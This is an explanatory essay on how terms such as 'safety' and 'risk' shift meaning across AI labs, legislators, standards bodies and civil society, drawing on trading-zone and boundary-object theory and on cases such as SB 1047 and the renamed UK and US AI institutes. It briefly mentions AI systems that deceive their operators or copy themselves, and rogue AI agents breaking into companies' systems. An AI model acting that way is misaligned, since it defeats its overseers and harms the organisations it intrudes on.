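# How AI safety terms change meaning between labs, regulators and civil society

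## The communities involved and two theories of how they communicate

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial-intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or behaviour that their makers did not intend. It began largely as a research subject, but legislators, standards committees, company policy teams and campaigners now work on it alongside researchers. They all use much the same terms, such as "safety", "risk", "robustness", "transparency" and "alignment", but often mean different things by them. A machine-learning researcher measures "robustness" by altering a model's inputs and counting the errors, whereas the European Union's AI Act makes it a legal duty.

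Most differences of this kind do no harm. They matter when a term appears in a law, a code or a company's public promise, and the people who must act on the text disagree about what it requires. Historians and sociologists of science have studied similar situations for decades, mainly in physics and biology. Two of their ideas, the trading zone and the boundary object, help explain how groups work together without agreeing on what their words mean, and why they sometimes fail.

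### Who uses the words, and for what

A lab here means a company, or a unit of one, that builds the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab needs safety terms that it can turn into tests, because it has to decide whether to release a model. It also needs terms for its public promises, and a narrowly worded promise is easier to keep than a broad one. Machine-learning researchers, many of whom work for labs, want a measurement attached to each term so that they can compare results across papers. They will usually accept a narrow definition if it is precise.

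Legislators need wide wording because a statute has to cover systems that nobody has built yet and has to win a majority. Regulators then have to apply that wording to companies whose lawyers dispute it. Standards bodies, the committees that write technical specifications, have to turn it into requirements that an auditor can check. Civil society (rights groups, consumer and child-protection bodies, campaigners, and independent experts outside government and industry) tends to want terms that name a harm to people and identify who is responsible for it. A rights group may see a definition that leaves out everything unmeasurable as an evasion, even if researchers like it for that reason.

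Much of the argument over wording concerns one statute, the EU AI Act of 2024. It sorts AI systems into tiers by risk, defined as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It bans a short list of practices, such as harmful subliminal manipulation, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses job candidates. Some other systems, including chatbots, need only make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, and the rest are largely unregulated by the Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". All these duties are worded generally, and *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how other documents are meant to supply the detail. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and a product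 that meets one is presumed to comply with the law. For general-purpose models, a code of practice serves a similar purpose under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those rules. When the paper was written, the Commission had not yet adopted the sector-specific standards that companies need in practice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies have therefore had the text of their obligations for years without knowing what would count as compliance.

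### Trading zones

The historian of physics Peter Galison developed the first of the two ideas in answer to Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that scientists on either side of a theoretical revolution speak languages that can't be fully translated into one another. "Mass" was a favourite example, since Newton's mass and Einstein's are different concepts. Galison countered in *Trading Zone* that four theorists in the early twentieth century, Einstein among them, held conflicting views of what an electron's mass was, yet all accepted that experimenters' measurements of it bore on their theories. The experimenters measured it by bending the paths of fast electrons in electric and magnetic fields, and one of the theorists, Hendrik Lorentz, conceded defeat because of one set of measurements. The theorists had no common concept of mass, but they could agree with the experimenters about photographic plates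 and electric fields.

Galison's explanation comes from anthropologists who study trade. In one Colombian valley, peasants and landowners do business every day. Some of the peasants believe that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child will return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowners do not believe this. The two groups can still trade eggs, because buyer and seller only have to agree on the terms of the sale. A trading zone is a setting like this, where groups with different languages and aims cooperate by agreeing locally on how to exchange things, without resolving their other disagreements.

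Radar is the best example of the mechanism. From late 1940, physicists and radio engineers worked side by side at the Radiation Laboratory at MIT to build microwave radar. The engineers' usual calculations failed because microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the energy radiates away from them. The physicists had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which did apply, but nobody could solve them afresh for every cavity in a device that the armed forces needed soon. The theorist Julian Schwinger and his co-workers first derived rules for practical calculation from the equations. Then they adopted an engineers' technique, the "equivalent circuit". An engineer designing a radio replaces the loudspeaker on paper with a simple circuit that gives the same output for the same input, which avoids having to calculate how the loudspeaker vibrates. Schwinger's group did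 the same for the hollow pipes and cavities of microwave equipment, and the engineers could then use the substitute circuits in their ordinary algebra.

Galison insists that none of this was translation. Neither group had an equivalent circuit for a microwave cavity before the war. The circuit left out most of what a physicist could say about the field inside the cavity, and it did not quite match the voltages and currents engineers were used to. Both groups could use the term because its meaning was so limited.

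Shared terms like these can grow into what linguists call a contact language, and Galison uses the linguists' names for its stages. A jargon is a handful of terms for a particular purpose. A pidgin is a simplified language, made from elements of at least two others, that nobody speaks as a mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. The radar laboratory produced a jargon that combined bits of field theory and circuit talk. Galison's example of a scientific creole is biochemistry, which began between two disciplines and now trains its own students.

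That growth is not guaranteed. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison mentions "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to establish after 1945 but that more or less vanished. He also describes a trading zone between mathematicians and string theorists that began with a single number. In 1990 a group from each field had counted the curves of a certain type on a certain surface, though neither group could follow the other's methods. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected result matched the physicists' number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

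Galison limits the idea to cases where each side has a reasonably stable culture of its own, with practices and values that go together. Labs and legislatures clearly meet this condition. "Civil society" may not, because a child-protection charity and a group that campaigns about human extinction have few working practices in common, and it would be a mistake to expect both to mean the same thing by "safety".

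### Boundary objects

The second idea comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, where people with very different aims built one collection. Joseph Grinnell, the director, wanted evidence for a theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection, so he needed animals with exact records of where and when they had lived. Annie Alexander, who paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife before it disappeared. The university administration cared about funding and prestige. Backwoods trappers, who supplied some of the rarer animals, cared about money. Alexander complained in a letter that it was next to impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

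Star and Griesemer call an object that all these groups can use, such as a bobcat, a boundary object. It is "plastic" enough for each group to adapt it to its own needs, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". The groups treat the object loosely when they work together and much more specifically when they work on their own. One group treats the bobcat as merchandise, another as a piece of vanishing California, and another as a data point on the range of a subspecies. A boundary object can also be abstract, so a word or a legal category may qualify.

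Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success equally to boundary objects and to Grinnell's standard methods, which are easy to overlook when one borrows the concept of boundary objects for another field. Grinnell set precise rules for collecting, labelling and storing specimens, and he thought label-writing too important to leave to an ordinary clerk. He could use specimens from any collector who followed the rules, even one who did not care about evolution.

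Star and Griesemer distinguish four kinds of boundary object. A repository is an ordered collection from which each group takes what it wants. An ideal type is a description, such as that of a species, which fits many cases loosely but none exactly. Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents, such as the outline of California on conservationists' and ecologists' maps. A standardised form is a sheet that everyone fills in the same way. The word "safety" on its own is closest to an ideal type. A reporting template that a regulator sends to labs is a standardised form, which leaves much less room for different interpretations.

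Galison treats the boundary object as a limiting case of the trading zone, in which the groups share a list of items but no rules for combining them. The museum's collection served several disciplines but never became a discipline itself. By the same reasoning, labs and legislators who both use "robustness" in their documents share an item. They would begin to have a shared language if they also agreed on which test results should lead to which legal consequences.

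### How far the groups merge, and who forces whom

The museum's contributors took part more or less willingly, but regulation is different. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) allow for this difference in *Trading zones revisited*. They extend their earlier model, which describes any cooperation between groups with different languages by how far the groups eventually merge and how much coercion it takes to bring them together.

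| | The groups merge | The groups stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Little coercion** | "Inter-language" zone: a new common language, as in biochemistry | "Fractionated" zone: boundary objects, interactional expertise, ambassadors |
| **Much coercion** | One group's language displaces the other's | "Enforced" zone: bought-in deliverables |

In a fractionated zone, the groups share only part of their worlds. This may be an object, as at the museum, or a language, through interactional expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in another group's technical language without the ability to do its work, and not every member of a group needs it. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors sent some colleagues to spend time among astronomers. These ambassadors could later tell the physicists how astronomers would react to a plan, for example that astronomers would rather receive too many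 alerts than too few. A group can also recruit someone who first trained in the other field.

With deliverables, by contrast, only the buyer has to understand what the work is for. The physicists might order a seismometer of a given sensitivity for a given spot, and the installer need not know that there is a detector nearby or why anyone wants the readings. Collins and colleagues compare the supplier to a galley slave who pulls an oar without knowing that it moves a ship, a comparison they admit is brutal. They also describe how such an arrangement failed when they hired a software firm themselves. They expected the firm to adjust the program as it came to understand their research, but it followed the written specification and charged extra for anything else. They advise buyers who cannot fully specify their needs in advance to bring the expertise in-house.

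A regulator's demand that a lab test its model and report the results partly fits the enforced corner. The lab has to comply, the two sides stay distinct, and the lab can produce the document without sharing the regulator's purpose. But the buyer of a seismometer knows what to ask for and what to do with it, whereas a regulator who asks for an "adequate" evaluation often knows less about evaluations than the lab does. In this important respect the demand is much closer to the software contract, which suggests that a regulator without in-house experts will get what it literally asked for. Codes of practice move the relationship some way towards the fractionated corner, since labs can help draft them and choose whether to sign. Civil-society groups cannot compel anyone, so they depend on having members who can argue technical points competently.

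Even under coercion, influence can run in both directions. The radar physicists had far more prestige than the engineers, yet the engineers' way of calculating changed physics. Schwinger carried their habit of ignoring everything except input and output into his later work on quantum theory. Some linguists think that when groups of unequal power come into contact, the stronger group tends to supply the vocabulary and the weaker group the grammar. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, though he does not claim it as a rule. If the pattern holds for AI, the law would probably provide the words, and the labs would provide the procedures that determine what those words mean in practice.

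### What the theories can get wrong

In a later article, which appeared in French as *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star complained that most people who used the idea of the boundary object had fixed on one component, the freedom to interpret the object in different ways. They neglected the working arrangements around it and the movement between the loose shared version and the specific local ones. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online commentary on the article, stresses that for Star such objects arise where groups have to work together on a task and so share a need for information. Collins and colleagues warn in a footnote that the term is "often used rather loosely" and that anyone who uses it should check that it explains something.

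"Trustworthy AI" is a boundary object between a minister and an engineer only if both use the phrase in some joint task, such as certifying a product. If they mean different things by it and have no such task, the phrase is just vague.

Charlotte Lee, who studies collaborative work, raised a different problem. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, she observed that the museum's objects already had a structure. A bird has distinct features regardless of what anyone thinks, and Grinnell had his standards. In many projects, participants have to work out the structure as they go, using drafts, tables, prototypes and summaries, which Lee calls "boundary negotiating artifacts". Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that the AI Act also lacks a ready-made structure, since its requirements are abstract and the standards are late. They think some legal uncertainty is useful because it leaves room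 for companies and authorities to work out together what a requirement should mean. The argument is reasonable but so far mostly theoretical. It also depends on the two sides knowing that they have something to negotiate.

Groups that share a term may not know that they read it differently. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, call such a term a "counterfeit boundary object". The groups' readings are incompatible, but each group believes that the other reads the term as it does. The paper is mainly concerned with words from psychology, such as "learning" and "values", in rules for AI systems. In its account, people who share a genuine boundary object cooperate while knowing that their readings differ. The 1989 definition does not include this condition, so the paper is adding to the theory. The museum case supports the addition on at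 least one side, because Alexander knew that trappers valued a skin only for its price.

The condition is useful because it separates disagreements that people can manage from ones they cannot see. It is also hard to establish, since that requires evidence of what each side believed about the other. And a hidden difference may have no effect. Lasser-Chere and colleagues begin with Microsoft's response to its erratic Bing chatbot in 2023, when the company wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused". They concede they cannot show that different vocabulary would have led to different engineering decisions.

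### Three questions for each case

A counterfeit term can cause what may be called a translation failure, in which the parties read a shared word differently without noticing, and this changes a decision. Almost any dispute over AI policy contains a word that the two sides define differently, so it is easy to see translation failures where there are none. Three questions help identify the real ones.

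1. **Did the parties read the term differently at the time?** The evidence has to date from before the quarrel: drafts, consultation responses, minutes. Later statements are weak evidence, because a company accused of breaking a promise has every reason to discover that it had always understood the promise differently.

2. **Did a decision depend on it?** Some clause, threshold or commitment should have come out differently if both sides had used the word in the same way. If the lab would have run the same test and the regulator would have accepted it, the difference in meaning was real but idle.

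3. **Would interests, cost or strategic ambiguity explain the outcome as well?** A lab may oppose a broad definition of "risk" because it understands the definition and does not want to pay for it. Strategic ambiguity is wording that negotiators leave vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. From outside it looks very like a translation failure, since two groups sign one text and later read it in two ways, but the people in the room knew what they were doing. There may also be a duller cause. The mathematicians and the string theorists had different methods and different vocabularies, and what separated their two numbers was a mistake in a computer program.

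## "Safety": which harms the word covers

"Safety" has very different meanings in two American texts written less than two years apart. The first, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), is a statement of principles without legal force. It lists five protections that everyone in America should have, beginning with protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems". It lists protection from discrimination by algorithms separately.

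The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, the longer text behind the Blueprint's first principle, gives examples of the harms the principle is meant to prevent. Hundreds of hospitals used a model that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, and an independent study found that it did worse than its designer claimed and tired out staff with false alarms. Stalkers followed their victims with a gadget made for finding lost property. A policing algorithm kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited often, because it had learned from records of their earlier arrests. Under the Blueprint, developers should consult the people affected, test a system in conditions close to real use, compare its performance with that of people already doing the job, and be ready not to deploy it.

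The second text is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known by its number, SB 1047. It applied only to "covered models", which at first meant models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, plus costly modified versions of them. Developers had to take reasonable care that such a model did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's critical harms were:

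- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Developers also had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state's attorney general. The term covered only events that raised the risk of a critical harm, so it would not have included a model wrongly rejecting a thousand loan applications.

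Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them for high-risk decisions. A successor bill in 2025 kept the focus on disasters. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the bill's threshold as 50 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.

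Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the Blueprint with SB 1047 and concluded that a model could be safe under either one and unsafe under the other. Wang is clearly right that a model could be safe under SB 1047 and unsafe under the Blueprint. The sepsis model cost nowhere near $100 million to train, so SB 1047 would not have applied to it, whatever happened to the patients. A model that met the Blueprint's expectations could also still cause a critical harm, because the Blueprint contains no test for weapons knowledge and no threshold above which a developer must hold a model back. But it does cover "purposeful misuse" and foreseeable uses beyond the intended one, so a developer who took it seriously would have had to think about cyberattacks too. The Blueprint's idea of safety is wider than SB 1047's but much less exact about the worst cases.

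Wang traces the two meanings to different intellectual traditions. The Blueprint's meaning comes from conventional safety science, which tries to keep the risks of a technology in normal use below an acceptable level. SB 1047's meaning comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, one of its founders, warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Wang argues that "safety" can serve both traditions because it is a boundary object, a term that groups can share while understanding it differently. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the word for everything from civil rights to biosecurity. Days later, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential for her" when a woman's abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. Wang takes this as asking "safety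 for whom?" and thinks regulators should keep that question open. Wang also warns that the word's looseness can let export controls on chips, which are mostly about competition with China, pass as safety measures, so that nobody debates the trade-offs.

The Blueprint and SB 1047 are a poor example of a boundary object by Star's stricter standard, which requires a joint task. Nobody had to apply the two documents together, so the shared word did not help anyone coordinate. The executive order is a better example because it assigned work under a single text to agencies with different concerns. The government AI safety institutes may be the best example, since their staff had to decide which tests to run in the name of safety.

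### What researchers say they mean

Many AI safety researchers would define their field broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this broad definition the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this is only the "manifest" concept, the one people in the field think they are using. The "operative" concept is the one that actually determines what they count as AI safety. Research on biased hiring software or leaked personal data clearly fits the stated definition, but they argue that in practice the field often treats it as marginal or as a different subject.

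They find two narrower concepts in use. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is mainly or only about disasters that future systems might cause, so it excludes bias, privacy and the environmental harm AI does. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in a designed system, estimates how likely they are and tries to reduce them. This conception can include bias, privacy and environmental harm, but it excludes much of the theory behind fears of extinction, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, because that theory does not use engineering methods.

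Most of the evidence for the Catastrophic Conception consists of quotations. An influential paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. These passages show that a narrow definition circulates alongside the broad one. They are weaker evidence that the narrow definition guides decisions, since people's mission statements may not match what they do. Records of which projects won grants or places at conferences would be better evidence of that.

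One step in the argument is also disputable, because some of the quoted researchers write about "AGI safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. If AGI safety is a subfield, its focus on extinction excludes nobody from the wider field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these researchers mean the whole field, and point to an overview by the researcher Samuel Bowman that uses "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably. This is plausible for Bowman but harder to establish for the other researchers quoted.

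Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that practice should follow the broad definition. A good concept of the field, they argue, should explain why its central projects belong together and help reduce harm. The boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and which experts governments consult, so a boundary that leaves out work on present harms can indirectly make those harms worse. But even the Safety Conception leaves out a good deal that civil society cares about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI, or about justice for people it has already harmed, are mostly not about preventing harm, so a rights group's main concern could still fall outside the definition.

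### Has the meaning spread?

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe "safety" as a word whose meaning has broadened over time. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts related to harm tend to widen. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later spread vertically, to milder cases such as single or unintended acts, and horizontally, to new settings such as adult workplaces and the internet.

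One baseline for "safety" comes from safety science and from industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which governs safety-related electronic systems. Under this baseline, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health has traditionally meant death, physical injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

Fearnley and Habli argue that the word has since expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder ones. It now includes human extinction and systemic injustice, such as discrimination by hiring software or damage to democratic institutions. The threshold for harm to health has dropped from trauma to anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot, and some researchers now want safety tests to include a mental-health benchmark. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to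 the technology. The systems that safety engineers used to assess followed fixed rules in a closed setting. A chatbot talks to millions of people and adapts to each of them, so it can do kinds of harm that older systems could not.

One of their examples of vertical creep, the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, is doubtful. They quote the ban as covering "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 draft. The adopted Act refers to "significant harm", which can include psychological injury but sets a threshold of severity, so the ban does not clearly lower the threshold.

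The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Creep is a change in usage over time, and the people who made "AI safety" a common phrase were mostly not the people who wrote IEC 61508. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase, and they cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped to found the field on worries about future systems with the wrong goals. For that community, the phrase originally referred to extinction, and bias was added later. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular.

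Extinction also fits the baseline better than their account suggests. It is harm to human health on the largest possible scale, and it is unusual in that nobody can estimate its likelihood from past accidents. They class it as a new kind of harm partly because people who worry about it also worry about losing human autonomy. That is reasonable, but loss of autonomy is only part of what people fear. Their examples show that a certification engineer and an AI policy writer now mean different things by "safe". To show that the first meaning grew into the second, someone would have to count uses of the word year by year.

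Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening of "safety" is good or bad overall. Their best argument for it is that, if the word could mean many things, a developer writing a safety case has to state which harms the case covers and why. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Against the widening, they cite the worry that a loose concept allows "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress in safety.

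Even before AI, a technology that was safe by a technical standard might not feel safe to the people it was used on. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, give the example of airport body scanners, which were meant to make flying safer, but passengers objected to such an intimate search.

### Objections from both sides

Some people who work on extinction risk have objected to broadening the meaning of "safety". Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly, because he sees them as different problems that need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.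 Others in the industry feared that if "safety" came to include arguments about bias and content moderation, conservatives would dismiss all safety work, including work on bioweapons, as "woke AI".

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint, told Albergotti that academic researchers, and later the trust-and-safety teams at technology companies, had always used "safety" broadly. She said the newcomers were those who wanted to restrict it to technical problems with future systems, citing the UK's AI Safety Institute as an example. Yudkowsky and Nelson are both right about their own communities. Before chatbots became popular, the two groups had little contact and could use the word differently without conflict.

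Some critics on Nelson's side of the debate would rather not use the word at all. One is Chen, policy director at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) argues that treating present harms as safety issues hurts campaigners. If pervasive surveillance and the weak position of workers become "safety" issues, Chen argues, the available remedies shrink to audits, standards and reports, and nobody questions the business model. Chen cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". By Murakawa's account, this promise directed reform towards better police procedure and away from police violence. A single case from another field cannot show that AI policy will go the same way, but Chen's objection does show that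 a broader definition would not satisfy every critic of the narrow one.

### Which words appear near "safety"

All these arguments rely on quotations that somebody chose. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, counted words instead. They collected official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To measure the association between two terms, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

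NPMI(x, y) = log₂[ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only ever appear together.

| Texts | Term most closely associated with "safety" | NPMI | Windows containing that term | Of these, windows also containing "safety" |
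|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| US | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability (*wending*) | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as does the German *Sicherheit*. English usually uses "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. In the EU, AI is a product that needs a certificate, and safety means that it does not injure people. In the United States, it is a system that must perform reliably. In China, it is part of the country's social infrastructure, and *anquan* means keeping society stable. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

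The counts in the table only partly support this conclusion. The European result rests on hundreds of windows, though "health and safety" is also a stock phrase in European product law. The American result rests on very little evidence. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows but was mentioned only once, because the program counts a single mention in 15 successive windows as it moves through the text. "Reliability", which came second with 0.342, was also mentioned only once. NPMI tends to give high scores to rare words that happen to appear next to the word being studied.

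That single mention may come from a sentence in the Blueprint that lists reliability, robustness and safety among the separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The Blueprint slightly predates the stated period, but its usual phrase, "automated system", is the most frequent term in the American texts. If the Blueprint is the source, the main American finding comes from a sentence that treats robustness as separate from safety. "Harm" is a better guide to the American meaning, because it appears in 147 of the 280 windows that contain "safety".

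The corpora are also small and unlike one another. Working backwards from the published scores gives about 2,000 windows for the United States, 6,200 for China and 7,400 for the EU. The AI Act alone has tens of thousands of words, so the program probably moved its window over texts already reduced to their key terms, and 15 key terms can span much more than a clause of the original text. The European material includes a long product-safety statute and the American material an executive order, which would differ in vocabulary even if their drafters agreed about safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so much of the American column describes a policy that no longer exists.

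The Chinese score for "stability" is low (0.242), with "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225) close behind. It is far too low to support Guo and Zhang's claim that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with maintaining social order. A fairer comparison would merge "safety" and "security" in the English texts before counting, since *anquan* covers both. Some of the apparent difference between China and the West may simply reflect this difference in vocabulary.

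### Two institutes lose the word

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and each removed "safety" from the institute's name in 2025. Official documents describe the British institute's remit before and after the change.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four priorities for early testing: abilities that help criminals and attackers, effects on society, how well a model's safeguards work, and loss of control, for example a system that deceives its operators or copies itself. The effects on society included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also promised work on "social harms like bias and misinformation". An early progress report from the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an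 Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its research on societal impacts.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he justified the new name by citing "the priorities they have always focussed on". Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. Loss of control stayed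 in the remit, since Kyle warned in both the statement and the letter that risks may come "from the models themselves".

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute before and after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, said that its focus had been on security from the start. That does not fit the 2023 document, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities". The institute's stated remit clearly shrank, but it is harder to tell how much its work did, because the document lists planned tests rather than completed ones.

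Civil society groups criticised the change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing". The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page says the institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

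The American change went further in tone. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. Albergotti had described the old mandate as stretching from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The new task list omits privacy and jobs and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention loss of control, which is largely a worry about the future and so hard to count as "demonstrable". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with labs and its testing of their models. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology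 abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". They were looking at different parts of the announcement. The Institute's core activity, testing models by agreement with their makers, continued, but the official reasons for it changed.

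In 2026 the work of the US government's AI centre became harder to check. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework was still unpublished the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Without publications,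 outsiders cannot compare its work with what the institute did under its first name. Both news organisations still called it the US center for AI safety in their headlines.

### Was it a translation failure?

The parties knew that they read "safety" differently, and there is good evidence of the difference from before the renamings. Harris publicly challenged the narrow reading in 2023, and in 2024 Yudkowsky and Nelson each described the other side's usage in order to reject it. A difference is most likely to go unnoticed between English and Chinese, where a declaration on "AI safety" becomes one on *anquan*. Even there, Guo and Zhang write that policymakers can understand each other's texts, and they give no case of negotiators being misled.

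Some decisions depended on which harms the word "safety" covers. The clearest example is British, where bias and discrimination were among the institute's stated priorities until a minister removed them. A similar dispute over harms to fundamental rights arose during the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose models. SB 1047 is a weaker example because the bill defined its harms in detail and would have had the same effect with a different word in the title.

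Interests and strategic ambiguity explain these events better than misunderstanding does. Chen observed in 2023 that the term "safe AI" helped politicians bring together two camps that disagreed. By 2025 the British and American governments wanted to promote AI and be tough on security, and the broad meaning had become a burden. Kyle told Parliament which subjects the institute would not cover and which programmes would cover them instead, so he almost certainly understood what the old name had included.

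## "Risk": company safety frameworks and risk-management standards

People who agree on which harms matter still have to decide how much of each they will accept. Engineers and regulators usually discuss this in terms of "risk", but the main standards define the word in two ways, and most labs work with a third idea.

Under ISO 31000, a risk-management guide for organisations of any kind, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be a gain. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees follow when they write safety standards, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act has almost the same definition. Most labs instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon, at which the lab has to take extra precautions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk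 Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these thresholds as a proxy for risk, because they do not directly express how likely or severe the harm would be.

Each approach leaves something out. ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives, so harm to strangers counts only if avoiding it is one of them. A company can also "treat" a risk by insuring itself, which does nothing for the people who get hurt. Guide 51's definition leaves out benefits and works badly for harms that nobody knows how to quantify. That matters little for a power tool, but the AI Act applies the same formula to fundamental rights, and the severity of discrimination is hard to measure. A capability threshold omits both the probability and the amount of harm.

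### Probability, severity and tolerance

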